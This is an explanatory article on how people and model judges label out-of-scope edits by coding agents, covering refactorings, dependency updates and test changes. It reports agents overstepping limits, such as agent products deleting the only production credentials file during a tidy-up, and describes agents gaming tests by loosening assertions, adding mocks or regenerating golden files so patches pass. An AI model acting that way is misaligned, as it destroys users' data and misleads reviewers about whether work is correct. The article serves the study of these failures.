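# Who Should Judge Whether a Coding Agent Changed Too Much: Professional Developers, Generalist Raters and Model Judges

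## What counts as an out-of-scope code change, and who is asked to judge it

A coding agent is a language model that reads a code repository, edits files and runs commands to carry out a request. The request may be a line typed by a developer or an issue, which is an entry on a project's public tracker where someone reports a fault or proposes a feature. The agent searches the repository for the relevant code, changes it, runs the program, reads the output and repeats these steps until it stops. The result is a patch, or diff, the set of lines the agent added, removed or altered. In most open-source projects, the patch is then submitted as a pull request, and a maintainer (a developer who decides what the project merges) reviews it.

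Coding agents often change more than the request mentions. An agent sent to fix a crash may also refactor the surrounding code, restructuring it without changing its behaviour. It may upgrade a dependency, an outside package the project relies on, or edit the tests that check whether the code still works. Reviewers welcome some of these changes, but others break things, and many are harmless but take a long time to review. An out-of-scope change, or overreach, is any change the request does not authorize, whether or not it does harm. Researchers who want to measure how often agents overreach, and companies that want to train them not to, need patches labelled, and the labels may depend on who judges them.

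Automated tests alone cannot determine whether an agent changed too much. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, pairs resolved issues from 12 open-source Python projects with the pull requests that closed them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the agent receives the issue text and the code but not the tests. Two sets of tests then run on its patch. Tests in the first set fail before the gold patch (the human-written solution that the project merged) and pass after it, so they check that the agent solved the problem. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the gold patch, so they catch accidental damage. A patch that passes both sets counts as a full solution even if it also renames forty functions.

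### Stated and implied scope

The stated scope of a request is what it spells out, and its implied scope is what a competent person would take it to include without being told. In a project that documents its parameters, for example, a request to add a parameter to a function also covers documenting it. Users rarely list what is off limits, so most of the boundary is implied.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *Overeager Coding Agents*. They call an action overeager if the prompt does not authorize it, "explicitly or implicitly", and it either changes something (a file, a running process, a network connection) or reads from a list of sensitive places, such as the folder that holds login keys. Intentions and reads of ordinary files do not count. In their running example, a user asks in casual language for a tidy-up of a directory with five files: two project files, two pieces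 of trash and `.env.old`, the only copy of the production credentials. A cautious agent deletes the trash and asks about the rest. Three of the four agent products they ran on this prompt destroyed the credentials file.

For anyone who collects labels, the most useful experiment by Qu and colleagues tests the wording of the request. They prepared each scenario in two versions, identical to the byte except that one included a block stating the scope of the user's consent. On Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 17.1% of runs included an overeager action without the block, compared with 0.0% with it. Removing the block raised the rate by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points on every base model that they ran under several agent products. They argue that when the prompt states the boundary, an agent only has to check its actions against the text, so the benchmark no longer measures whether the agent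 can infer a boundary.

The same presumably holds for a rater. Expertise should matter little when checking a patch against a written list of permitted files, but it could matter more when the rater must work out what the user would have agreed to. Qu and colleagues largely avoid that problem because they define the boundary as part of each scenario and use fixed rules to decide whether a run crossed it. That works for a deleted credentials file, but nobody can list in advance every refactoring that a bug fix might reasonably include.

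### Requested, needed, acceptable

Suppose a developer writes, "Fix the crash when the date field is empty." The agent finds that the crash happens inside the project's date-parsing package and that a newer release handles empty fields, so it raises the version number. A rater could judge this edit by whether the developer requested it, whether it was needed, or whether the project would accept it. The developer didn't request it, since the message doesn't mention packages. It was arguably needed because the fault lies in the package, though a two-line check for an empty field would also stop the crash. The project might not accept it in this form, because other code may rely on the old release and the maintainers may want version changes in separate pull requests. Three raters who each used a different one of these criteria would disagree about the edit even if they agreed on the facts.

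Only the first two questions bear directly on overreach. The stated scope is what the developer requested, and the implied scope includes whatever is needed to fulfill that request. An edit that is neither requested nor needed is overreach even if the maintainers would welcome it, such as correcting a spelling mistake in an unrelated comment. An agent that makes a requested change has not overreached, even if a maintainer rejects the change.

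However, a project's conventions about what makes a change acceptable can also affect what counts as in scope. If a repository requires every bug fix to include a test and a changelog entry, a request for a bug fix implies both, and a rater who doesn't know the rule will count them as two unrequested edits. This is probably the main way that knowledge of a particular project, as distinct from programming skill, could change a label.

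Whether a change was needed can be hard to judge, because the answer depends on where the fault lies. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) gives an example from Matplotlib, a Python plotting library, in which tick labels that a user had hidden lost that setting after a call to clear the axes. Two of the methods compared in the paper produced patches of 45 and 50 lines in the file where the symptom appeared. These patches restored the settings after the code had destroyed them, and both failed the hidden tests. The paper's own method, in which one agent writes the patch, a second reviews it and a third criticizes the review, produced a patch of about 20 lines in a different file, at the place where the settings were lost, and it passed. A rater who treated distance from the reported symptom as a sign of overreach would have flagged the only correct patch.

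### A worked case: astropy-14182

Qiu and Gill contrast this success with a case where their method did worse, a failure they describe as scope creep. The task, astropy-14182, comes from Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. Astropy can write tables in reStructuredText, a plain-text format that uses rows of equals signs to frame a table and separate its header from its data. The issue requested a `header_rows` option on the writer, so that a table could show, for instance, each column's unit beneath its name. In a log in *HyperAgent* (2024), apparently from the same task, an agent also read the issue as a request about output.

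A single agent with no reviewer produced a 24-line patch that passed the new option through the two methods concerned, `__init__` and `write`. The patch passed the hidden tests, and Qiu and Gill judge that it stayed within scope. The three-agent method produced a 32-line patch that also added the option, but it removed a constant, `start_line=3`, and added a `read()` method. This patch failed the hidden tests, and Qiu and Gill call it an over-edit. They trace the extra edits to the planning stage, where the reviewing agent suggested that a user might call `read()` separately and the critic did not reject the point as out of scope.

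Astropy's developers eventually made both of the changes that Qiu and Gill regard as unnecessary, which complicates that verdict. An older copy of the file, in the source browser of the DragonFly BSD operating system, has `start_line = 3` and no `header_rows` option. Astropy's *RST* page in the older documentation lists a `write` method but no `read`. The current file, Gibbons's *Source code for astropy.io.ascii.rst*, has the option and a `read()` method, and no longer has the constant.

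One pull request probably made all the edits between the two snapshots of the file, though the snapshots alone don't prove it. The entry for number 14182 in Astropy's *Full Changelog* describes the ability to "read and write" reStructuredText tables with additional header rows. That feature needed a change to the constant, which set the line where the data begin, counting from zero. With one header row, the lines are equals signs, names, equals signs and data, so the data begin at line 3. A second header row for the units moves the data to line 4, and a reader still set to 3 would start on a row of equals signs. The current `read()` method therefore sets the starting line to 2 plus the number of header rows.

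The project accepted both extra edits, but they should be judged differently. The `read()` method was not requested, if Qiu and Gill's summary of the issue is right, and writing tables does not require it. It is needed if "support `header_rows`" means that Astropy should be able to read back the tables it writes, and there was a precedent for that interpretation. According to the changelog, the previous release had added the same option to the fixed-width table formats for both reading and writing, and the reStructuredText class builds on the fixed-width one. Someone who knew this could reasonably consider `read()` part of the implied scope. Removing the constant is closer to tidying, since a `read()` method that sets the value each time makes the constant redundant but does not require its removal.

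The failed tests also do not justify the over-edit label. They show that something in the 32-line patch was wrong. Since Astropy's own code contains the same kinds of edit, the likelier explanation is that the agent carried them out badly, which is a problem of correctness, not scope. Qiu and Gill's reading is still fair for a rater who has only the issue and the patch. A rater who also had the repository and its history might well have marked the 24-line patch as incomplete.

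### The raters and what they have in front of them

Most labelling projects draw on professional developers, generalist raters or model judges. A professional developer is paid to write software and may or may not know the project being judged. The 93 developers OpenAI engaged to screen SWE-bench tasks all had Python experience but were not necessarily experts in the repositories they judged. Researchers have also asked maintainers, the developers who do know the project, to judge agent patches. A generalist rater is a paid annotator who was not chosen for software skill. A model judge is a language model that gives a verdict on a patch or a log of the agent's actions.

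Studies can easily confuse who the rater is with what the rater can see. A careful generalist can decide whether the user asked for an edit by comparing the request with a plain summary of the patch. Deciding whether the edit was needed usually requires access to the repository, and often running the code without the edit. Whether the edit is acceptable depends on contribution rules, past reviews and the maintainers' habits, much of which may be unwritten. A developer who sees only the patch has to guess whether the edit was needed, and a model judge with access to the whole repository may be better placed to decide. If developers with access to the repository disagree with generalists who saw only a diff, the disagreement could come from differences in skill or in access.

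A diff shows only changes to the files a project tracks, so some overreach never appears in it. It does not show that the agent read a password file or deleted an untracked file, and projects commonly leave credential files untracked. Qu and colleagues therefore recorded each agent's shell commands and internal tool calls and compared the file system before and after the run. Raters need a log like this to catch such actions, whatever their training.

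Model judges can also cause out-of-scope changes. In the Astropy case, the reviewing agent, a kind of model judge, was the source of the extra edits. A model told to find problems in a patch will tend to find missing features rather than unrequested ones. Qiu and Gill conclude that future versions could include a critic that checks scope.

### Agreement corrected for chance

Studies of labelling usually report how far raters agree, and the raw percentage is misleading because two people who label at random will agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer and a generalist label the same 20 patches:

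| | Generalist: overreach | Generalist: in scope | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer: overreach** | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| **Developer: in scope** | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| **Total** | 12 | 8 | 20 |

The developer and the generalist agree on 16 of 20 patches, or 0.80. The developer marks overreach 40% of the time and the generalist 60%, so by chance they would both choose "overreach" on 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 of patches and "in scope" on 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, a total of 0.48. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.48) ÷ (1 − 0.48), or about 0.62.

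Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn from the pool of all labels differ. Here the pool has 40 labels, 20 of each kind, so that probability is 20/39, or about 0.51. Observed disagreement is 0.20, so alpha is 1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.61. For two raters and a yes-or-no label, the two measures give nearly the same value, but alpha also handles any number of raters, missing labels and graded scales.

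Neither percentage agreement nor kappa shows the direction of a disagreement. In the table, the generalist flagged all four disputed patches and the developer passed them. If the four had split two each way, kappa would be almost the same, at 0.60. Yet the first pattern suggests that the two raters apply different standards, while the second looks like noise, so anyone comparing kinds of rater needs the table. A high percentage of agreement also means little where overreach is uncommon. If each rater flagged only 3 of the 20 patches, with only one patch in common, they would still agree on 16 of the 20, but kappa would fall to about 0.22.

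No published study appears to have had developers, generalist raters and model judges label the same agent patches for overreach, so there is no kappa for the comparison that matters most here. The available evidence comes from related work by developers who screened benchmark tasks, maintainers who reviewed patches for their own projects, and annotation studies on material that was often not code. Qu and colleagues report a respectable kappa of 0.73 from re-annotating 50 samples, but a sample that small leaves it uncertain by something like 0.2 either way, and it applies to actions such as deleting files in scenarios with a boundary set in advance. Qiu and Gill cite a kappa of 0.75 between a model judge and human annotators, but that judge matched an agent's review comments with a human reviewer's and did not assess scope.

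## Refactoring mixed into a bug fix

Software researchers call a patch that mixes requested work with unrelated work a tangled change. A refactoring inside a bug fix is one of the hardest kinds to label, because the tests usually pass with or without it and it is sometimes how the developer fixes the bug. The label has to depend on how much the fix needs the refactoring.

### From necessary to unrelated

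The examples here come from an invented shop program that reads orders from a spreadsheet. Some fixes are impossible without restructuring. Suppose the request is "Dates from American customers come out with the day and month swapped":

```diff
-def parse_date(text):
+def parse_date(text, country):
     day, month, year = text.split("/")
+    if country == "US":
+        day, month = month, day
     return date(int(year), int(month), int(day))
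```

The old function received only the text, and 03/04/2025 is a valid date whether the day or the month comes first, so the function also needs the customer's country. Every call to `parse_date` must now pass a country, which could mean one-line edits in a dozen files. All of those edits are in scope, though a rater who counts files will think the agent changed too much.

Other refactorings only make the fix simpler. Suppose the program reads two dates with the same copied lines, and the request is "Fix the crash when a date field is empty":

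```diff
+def parse_date(text):
+    if not text:
+        return None
+    d, m, y = text.split("/")
+    return date(int(y), int(m), int(d))
+
 def load_order(row):
-    d, m, y = row["ordered"].split("/")
-    ordered = date(int(y), int(m), int(d))
-    d, m, y = row["due"].split("/")
-    due = date(int(y), int(m), int(d))
+    ordered = parse_date(row["ordered"])
+    due = parse_date(row["due"])
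     return Order(ordered, due)
```

The agent could have kept the duplication and added the same check twice. But the fix had to touch both places anyway, and anyone who undid the refactoring would have to rewrite the fix in another form. A competent person could reasonably do it this way, so the refactoring is within the implied scope. If the agent also switched ten other functions to the new helper, though none of them ever receives an empty date, those edits would be overreach.

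A refactoring can also tidy the lines that the agent is already editing:

```diff
 def parse_date(text):
-    d, m, y = text.split("/")
-    return date(int(y), int(m), int(d))
+    if not text:
+        return None
+    day, month, year = text.split("/")
+    return date(int(year), int(month), int(day))
```

The check for an empty field fixes the crash by itself, and the longer names are an optional improvement. By the strict definition they are overreach, though they take a reviewer only a few seconds to read. However, *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes* (Herzig and Zeller, 2013) argues that if a misleading method name caused the bug, renaming the method is part of the fix.

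Tidying code elsewhere is the easiest case. If the same patch also contains this edit, it is overreach, however sensible:

```diff
-def format_price(p):
-    return "%.2f" % p
+def format_price(price):
+    return f"{price:.2f}"
```

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example from a real project in *Refactoring Runaway*. The task in the issue was to remove three lines of dead code, but the agent produced 16,881 lines of structural changes across 89 files.

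A rater can often settle these cases by removing the refactoring and checking whether the fix still works. Herzig and Zeller describe a mechanical version of this by Dallmeier, who reduced bug fixes from two open-source projects to a set of changes that was enough to make the tests pass. On average, only half of the changed statements were responsible for the fix. But the procedure discards any change that the tests don't cover, including a fix for a second crash that nobody wrote a test for, so it is better for finding edits to question than for judging them.

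### How well people tell the cases apart

Herzig and Zeller were concerned with how tangled patches distort research data. Researchers who look for error-prone files often count the bug fixes that touched each one, so a tangled patch makes files changed for other reasons look faulty. To find out how common such patches are, Herzig and Zeller read changes from five open-source Java projects. Using the developer's message and the code, they labelled a patch tangled or untangled only when they had no doubt.

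Of the 3,047 bug fixes, they marked 298 as tangled and 251 as untangled, and left 2,498 (82%) undecided. The share marked as tangled ranged from 7% to 20% by project, the same range given in the abstract of the later journal version, *The impact of tangled code changes on defect prediction models*. These shares are lower bounds because some of the undecided fixes must also be tangled.

For anyone hiring raters, the share of changes left undecided matters more than the share found to be tangled. The classifiers were software engineers, but they didn't know the internals of the projects. Herzig and Zeller say that without a document describing a change, it is very hard for an outsider to judge whether it is tangled. They also declined to separate real tangled patches by hand, because that requires detailed knowledge of the project and the intention behind each edit. Their standard for labeling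 a change was strict, so raters who had to choose would have produced many more labels, but it isn't clear how good those labels would have been.

In *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020) had four people independently assign every changed line to one of six categories: part of the bug fix, refactoring, unrelated improvement, documentation, tests or whitespace. Raters could not skip a line or a difficult bug, and a label counted as agreed if at least three of the four chose it. The 64 people who labelled data were researchers and practitioners with a computing degree or at least a year of Java experience. The data set covers 289,904 lines from fixes for 2,328 bugs in 28 Java projects.

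Raters reached agreement on 85% of all lines and on 83% of lines in production code, meaning the program without its tests and examples. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.67. That is respectable, but the figure includes test files, which raters could label with one click.

In production code, the agreed labels were as follows:

| Label | Share of changed lines |
|---|---|
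| Part of the bug fix | 49.2% |
| Documentation | 21.7% |
| Whitespace | 7.4% |
| Refactoring | 3.7% |
| Unrelated improvement | 0.6% |
| No label chosen by three of the four raters | 17.4% |

Most of the disputed lines (14.3% of production lines) had at least one vote for "bug fix". The most common split was two votes for "bug fix" and two for "refactoring", followed by two for "bug fix" and two for "unrelated improvement". Exactly two of the four raters called a line a refactoring on about 6,700 lines, more than the 5,294 lines where at least three did. Herbold and colleagues calculate that random slips alone would have produced only about 570 lines with exactly two refactoring votes. So trained people looking at the same diff disagree about what counts as refactoring, and labeling more carefully wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

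Raters also mistake refactoring for bug fixing more often than the reverse. On lines where the group agreed on "refactoring", 13.7% of the individual labels were "bug fix", compared with 3.6% labeled "refactoring" on lines where the group agreed on "bug fix". A project that collects only one label per patch will therefore probably undercount unnecessary edits.

Some of the disagreement comes from the diff format. Herbold and colleagues describe a fix that wraps an existing line in a check:

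```diff
-a.foo();
+if (a != null) {
+    a.foo();
+}
```

The call to `a.foo()` hasn't changed, but the diff marks it as deleted and added again because it moved to the right. In the cases Herbold and colleagues checked, most raters counted all the lines as part of the fix. That seems right, since the call now runs under a condition, but a rater who had been told that whitespace changes are cosmetic might flag it. Rating instructions need to cover this case because it will come up often.

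None of this measures overreach directly. People wrote the patches, and the raters judged whether each line helped fix the bug, not whether anyone had authorized it. The raters also had broadly similar backgrounds, so the study cannot show whether generalists would do worse.

### How often coding agents do it

Tian and colleagues started from 128 Java issues in Multi-SWE-bench, a version of SWE-bench that covers several programming languages. They read every issue to confirm that none was mainly a refactoring request. The benchmark's public repository holds 4,608 agent patches for these issues, from 12 models each run in three agent frameworks (the programs that give a model its tools and manage its steps). The team dropped the patches that were empty or could not be applied and compared the remaining 3,693 with the 128 gold patches.

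Tian and colleagues detected refactorings with RefactoringMiner 3.0, which compares the code's syntax trees before and after a change. It recognizes over 100 kinds of refactoring, such as moving a class or extracting code into its own method. Two patches in which an agent had rolled the whole project back to an older version together produced 1,122 supposed refactorings, so they removed both, leaving 3,691.

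| Who wrote the patches | Patches | With at least one refactoring | Refactorings per patch | Kinds of refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human developers | 128 | 36.7% | 1.75 | 46 |
| All agents | 3,691 | 21.4% | 0.66 | 73 |
| SWE-agent | 1,435 | 25.9% | 1.19 | 73 |
| Agentless | 1,207 | 22.0% | 0.38 | 35 |
| OpenHands | 1,049 | 14.7% | 0.26 | 36 |

Agents refactored less often and less heavily than the human developers. This was true of all 12 models, whose refactoring rates ranged from 11.5% for Doubao-1.5-pro to 28.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents mostly made small edits, such as giving part of an expression its own variable name, while the developers more often extracted whole methods. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so agents running on late-2026 models may behave quite differently.

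Tian and colleagues also conclude that agents use a broader and often riskier range of refactorings. The evidence for "broader" is weak, because the agents' 73 kinds come from 2,429 refactorings and the humans' 46 from only 224, and a sample ten times larger will turn up more rare kinds. When the agent patches are split by model, into groups of roughly 250 to 360, only two of the 12 models use more kinds than the humans did.

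The evidence for "riskier" is a statistical model that predicts whether an agent's patch compiles, meaning whether the code can be built into a runnable program. It controls for task difficulty, model, framework and patch size. Refactoring was associated with an odds ratio of 0.42, which would lower a 50% chance of compiling to about 30%. Changes to whole methods had the worst odds ratio, 0.23, while refactorings that removed something were associated with better results. Refactoring had no significant association with passing the tests (odds ratio 1.09, p = 0.54).

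That association is real, but it covers only agent patches, so it doesn't show that agents refactor more dangerously than people. It also doesn't show that refactoring caused the failures. In one patch for Gson, a Java library for the JSON data format, the agent pasted an unrelated test class over the top of a source file, and RefactoringMiner recorded this as moving a class. An accident like that both breaks the build and adds to the refactoring count. Herbold and colleagues had similar trouble with version 1.0 of the tool. It marked 23,682 lines as refactoring, but their raters agreed that 21.6% of these were part of the bug fix.

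### Was the refactoring needed?

RefactoringMiner detects refactorings but cannot determine whether the fix needed them. To do this, Tian and colleagues built RefUntangle, which gives a language model the issue, the patch and the list of detected refactorings. The model judges whether the fix could work without each refactoring and whether the agent did the refactoring correctly. RefUntangle keeps the refactorings that are necessary and correct, repairs those that are necessary but faulty, and removes the unnecessary ones.

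Tian and colleagues had two models judge the refactorings. DeepSeek-V3.2 labelled 46% of them unnecessary, and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 58%. Yet DeepSeek found at least one unnecessary or faulty refactoring in 71% of the patches it assessed, and Gemini in only 50%. Those patches all contained refactorings, so the shares among all valid agent patches are only about 15% for DeepSeek and 11% for Gemini. These lower figures are the better starting point for estimating how many patches a labelling project will flag.

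I would not use even those as rates of overreach, because no large group of people checked the models' verdicts, as Tian and colleagues acknowledge. Under the prompt, the model must mark any refactoring it can't find in the diff as both unnecessary and unsafe. That combination was the largest category for both models, at 34% and 41%, and some of it may be detection errors. The prompt also allows only two answers on necessity. A refactoring is necessary if the fix cannot work without it and unnecessary if it is cosmetic cleanup unrelated to the fix, so neither answer fits the date helper, which makes a fix simpler.

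Among the patches it revised, RefUntangle raised the share that compiled from 20% to 30% with DeepSeek and from 19% to 47% with Gemini, and another 1.3% and 4.3% respectively went on to pass all the tests. But Tian and colleagues compared the revised patches only with the originals. A model told only to make the patches compile might have done as well, so the gain doesn't prove that the refactorings were the problem.

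### "Developers do it too"

Human developers refactor in 37% of their patches, but an agent that follows this practice isn't necessarily staying in scope. Developers working on their own project can decide to clean something up along the way, and the project can agree by merging the patch. The merge shows only that the project found the refactoring acceptable. An agent acting on someone else's request doesn't have the same permission to refactor unless it comes from the request or the project's habits.

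The human figures do rule out the opposite policy of penalizing every refactoring. Labels under that policy would flag more than a third of the patches these projects merged, and would rate the human developers worse than the agents. They would also treat the necessary `country` parameter like the rewritten `format_price`. An agent trained on them would learn to duplicate code instead of sharing it.

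A labelling project can test its instructions against this by mixing unmarked gold patches in with the agent patches and seeing how many the raters flag. If they flag close to 37% of the gold patches, they are probably reacting to refactoring as such rather than asking whether the fix needed it. Raters should also record how large an unneeded edit is, so that two renamed variables don't count as much as a reorganized package.

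### Patches that are too narrow

Raters who have learned to look for overreach may start to treat the smallest patch as the safest. Suppose a shop's checkout page and its account page both use one function to clean up phone numbers, and the request is "Checkout rejects phone numbers with spaces." An agent could remove the spaces in the checkout code:

```diff
 def checkout(form):
-    phone = clean_phone(form["phone"])
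+    phone = clean_phone(form["phone"].replace(" ", ""))
```

Or it could change the shared function:

```diff
 def clean_phone(text):
-    return text.replace("-", "")
+    return text.replace("-", "").replace(" ", "")
```

The checkout patch can't affect anything else, which makes it look more disciplined. But if the shop means to have one rule for phone numbers, the account page will now reject numbers that checkout accepts, and the developers will have two rules to maintain. If the account page has a reason to be strict, the shared change goes too far. Both patches are equally short and would pass a test that submits a number with spaces at checkout. Only the project's documentation, history or developers can show which is right, and sometimes none of them do. In that case the agent should probably have asked, and the rater needs a "cannot tell" option. Herzig and Zeller's 2,498 undecided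 patches suggest that outsiders would use it often.

In Tian and colleagues' data, 1,340 agent patches were for issues that the human developer had resolved with some refactoring, and 942 of those patches (70%) contained none. Some of these agents may have patched a symptom where the code needed restructuring, and others may have found a smaller solution that was just as good, but we can't tell from these counts how often each happened. Refactoring had no clear link with passing the tests, so leaving it out can't have been disastrous on average, though tests are poor at detecting when a patch duplicates a rule.

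None of these studies counted patches that were too narrow, so there is no estimate of how often raters reward them. Even so, the rating form can easily include a question about whether the patch does too little, the right amount or too much. Raters can choose both "too little" and "too much" for a patch that misses the cause of the bug and tidies something else.

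## Dependency updates, test edits and other files the request did not mention

A rater can usually judge a refactoring by reading the code around it. For disputed edits to the package list, tests, documentation or settings, the patch often lacks the facts a rater needs to label them, such as what a new release of a package changed or whether the project requires a changelog entry.

### Dependencies

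Most projects list the packages they use directly in a manifest, a short file that developers edit by hand, such as `requirements.txt` in Python or `package.json` in JavaScript. A package manager reads the manifest and works out which releases to download, including any packages that the listed ones need. Many package managers then record the exact releases they chose in a lock file.

An agent can also stop the shop program's crash on empty date fields by raising the version of its date package, here called `datekit`, in the manifest:

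```diff
-datekit==2.4.1
+datekit==3.0.0
```

The patch is very small, but it replaces the whole package with another release. If 3.0.0 also started reading 03/04/2025 with the month first, many of the shop's order dates would change. To label the edit, a rater has to find out which release fixed the crash. If 2.4.2 did, the update to 3.0.0 went further than the request needed. By convention, a change in the first number means the release has incompatible changes, but the convention is unreliable. Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues interviewed 15 open-source developers for *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (2025), and almost all had encountered updates that broke their projects and packages that violated the numbering rules.

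A professional developer who doesn't know the project can still read the release notes and run the tests under the dependency's old and new versions, but whether the maintainers want a version change inside a bug fix depends on the project. Many projects use bots that propose updates in separate pull requests. In nf-core, a community that maintains scientific data pipelines, maintainers merged 98.46% of the pull requests from one such bot, Renovate, and 72.13% of those from another, Dependabot, according to *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026). Maintainers who use such a bot probably welcome updates, but may well prefer them separate from bug fixes.

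A manifest change usually makes the package manager rewrite the lock file, which can add hundreds of lines to the diff. Those lines may alter nothing in the program, for instance when a newer package manager writes the same packages in a new format, or they may upgrade thirty indirect packages unrelated to the fix. Lock-file changes that follow from a manifest change should get the same label as the manifest change, and any further upgrades are overreach.

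Reading the lock file is a poor way to check an agent's dependency changes. All five JavaScript developers Gamage and colleagues interviewed found their lock files too long and hard to read. Both Rust developers who kept a lock file in their project checked pull requests by regenerating the file and comparing the results. This takes the right command and little judgement. It works best soon after the agent's run, because a package manager may pick newer releases a month later.

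Patch size is therefore a bad guide to dependency changes, and to ordinary code changes too. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) studied 7,660 successful runs of GitHub's Copilot CLI agent with 18 models. They split each patch into blocks of changed lines, undid one block at a time and reran the task's tests. They flagged a block as unneeded if the tests still passed. As a check, they tested how well this flag identified code in functions that the human developer had never touched. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the flag scored 0.718 and block size scored 0.478.

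A new package is harder to label than a new version, because the rater has to know what the agent could have done without it. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, propose test tasks in which the right choice depends on the alternatives. In one, the agent must fix the parsing of dates in a standard format. The project already has a package that parses them, so adding another counts as a failure. In another, the agent must verify a cryptographic signature. Writing the code by hand counts as unsafe, so the right choice is an approved cryptography package. A developer with the repository can search for an existing package, but may not know the project's policy. One Go developer told Gamage and colleagues that he had asked a collaborator to copy a single file into the project instead of importing the whole package it came from, though an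 outside developer could easily have approved the import.

How often agents add packages is unclear. Singla and colleagues counted 53,277 dependency changes in 33,596 agent pull requests, of which 45% (about 24,000) were additions, 29.5% removals and 25.5% version updates. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, drew on the same collection but found only 2,128 additions, in 345 of 26,760 pull requests (1.3%). They covered fewer languages and ignored lock files, but those differences don't seem large enough to explain a tenfold gap. Their figure for TypeScript and JavaScript, 9 pull requests out of 7,480, looks especially low. Neither count separates packages the fix needed from those it didn't, as Singla and colleagues acknowledge for theirs.

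Singla and colleagues also report that agents update versions more often than humans, but their figures, 25.5% for agents and 15.8% for humans, are shares of all dependency changes. The human pull requests contained many more changes each, so by the same counts humans made about 1.5 version updates per pull request and agents about 0.4.

Reviewers seem somewhat wary of new packages. Twist and Zhang found that projects merged 57.4% of the agent pull requests that added one, compared with 72.5% of all agent pull requests. Part of that gap comes from the mix of languages. In Python and C#, which account for 320 of the 345 pull requests that added a package, the gap is about 11 points. Reviewers may also have objected to something else in those patches.

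Raters should also judge safety separately from scope. Singla and colleagues found that 2.46% of the package releases that agents introduced already had publicly known vulnerabilities, compared with 1.64% for humans, and that a safe release usually existed. If a fix needs a package and the agent picks a vulnerable release, the choice is bad but within scope. A rater can check the release in a public database without judging what the user asked for.

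Some dependency changes never reach the patch. An agent may run `pip install pandas` to inspect a spreadsheet and leave no trace of it in the project's files. This is ordinary work in a disposable copy of the project, but on the developer's own laptop the command might replace a package release that another program relies on. To judge the installation, a rater needs the command log and a description of the machine. A generalist who had both could probably label most cases if the instructions said which installations the user would accept. A simple script can find the install commands. A patch may also use pandas without listing it in the manifest, in which case the code will work for the agent but fail for anyone who doesn't already have pandas installed.

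### Tests

A test checks a program's results with assertions, which are lines that make the test fail if a stated condition is false. Agents add tests for a fix and update existing tests to match behaviour that the request changed. They also sometimes loosen or delete a test so that the patch passes, and a loosened test can look almost the same as an updated one.

Suppose the request is "Free delivery should start at 40 pounds, not 50." An existing test checks that an order of 45 pounds pays a delivery fee of 5. One agent edits it like this:

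```diff
 def test_delivery_fee():
-    assert delivery_fee(45) == 5
+    assert delivery_fee(45) == 0
```

Another agent does this:

```diff
 def test_delivery_fee():
-    assert delivery_fee(45) == 5
+    assert delivery_fee(45) >= 0
```

The `== 0` edit is in scope, because an order of 45 pounds should now be delivered free and the old assertion would fail. The `>= 0` edit accepts any fee that isn't negative, including the old fee of 5, so the test would pass even if the agent had changed nothing else. To someone who cannot read the assertion, the two edits look the same, because each changes the end of one line in a test file.

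Reading the assertion isn't always enough either. If the request had been "Make checkout faster", the `== 0` edit would mean that the agent had broken the delivery fee and rewritten the test to match. The rater also needs the request, and sometimes needs to know what the shop intends to charge. Running the edited test on the old program helps too, because a test of the new rule should fail there, but the `>= 0` version passes.

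An agent can also weaken a test without changing its assertion. Many tests use mocks, which stand in for slow or external parts of the program. If a mock replaces the function that contains the fault, the test runs the mock instead of the faulty code. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports that 36% of agents' commits to tests added mocks, compared with 26% of other commits to tests. Most mocks are legitimate, so the higher rate is not evidence of cheating, but it is a reason to review added mocks closely.

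Other tests compare the program's output with a golden file, a stored copy of the expected output. When an agent regenerates the golden file, the expected output becomes whatever the program now prints. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,259 performance fixes by agents and found that 472 (37%) changed a test file. 85% of the test files that OpenAI's Codex agent touched already existed, and most of those were regenerated golden files in one project, mochilang/mochi. A performance fix shouldn't normally change a program's results, so a rater would have to know whether those files hold results or other output that may legitimately differ in a faster program.

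Deleting a test can be right when the code it tested no longer exists. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) cite a study of six Java programs which found that this was the usual reason developers deleted failing tests. They also point out that adding a test is largely self-contained, while changing or deleting one requires understanding what it checks and why that should change. Labelling a changed or deleted test requires the same understanding, so a developer with the repository has a large advantage over a rater with only a summary.

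Milanese and colleagues compared 18,375 merged pull requests that involved agents with 95,759 that showed no sign of them, within 391 Java projects and adjusting for patch size. With an agent, the odds that a pull request added tests were at least 50% higher, the odds that it modified tests were 24% to 30% lower, and the odds that it deleted tests were 23% to 49% lower. Similarly, only 3 of the 472 performance fixes that changed tests removed any. Agents therefore don't seem to delete tests habitually, at least in work that projects accept. Maintainers may have rejected patches that deleted tests, and neither study counted loosened assertions.

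New tests are much more common. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026) found that the share of agent pull requests touching a test file rose from 31% to 52% during 2025. Goel and colleagues studied runs on SWE-bench Verified, the screened version of SWE-bench, and found that 81.5% of patches edited a test file. Tests made up 61% of what they call extra edits, but an extra edit isn't necessarily overreach. The benchmark resets test files before grading a patch, so Goel and colleagues could not tell which test edits were needed and counted all of them as extra.

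The same problem affects their comparison of patch sizes. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer, but SWE-bench stores the developer's tests separately, so the comparison counts test changes for agents but not for developers. Excluding test files, the ratio was 1.09.

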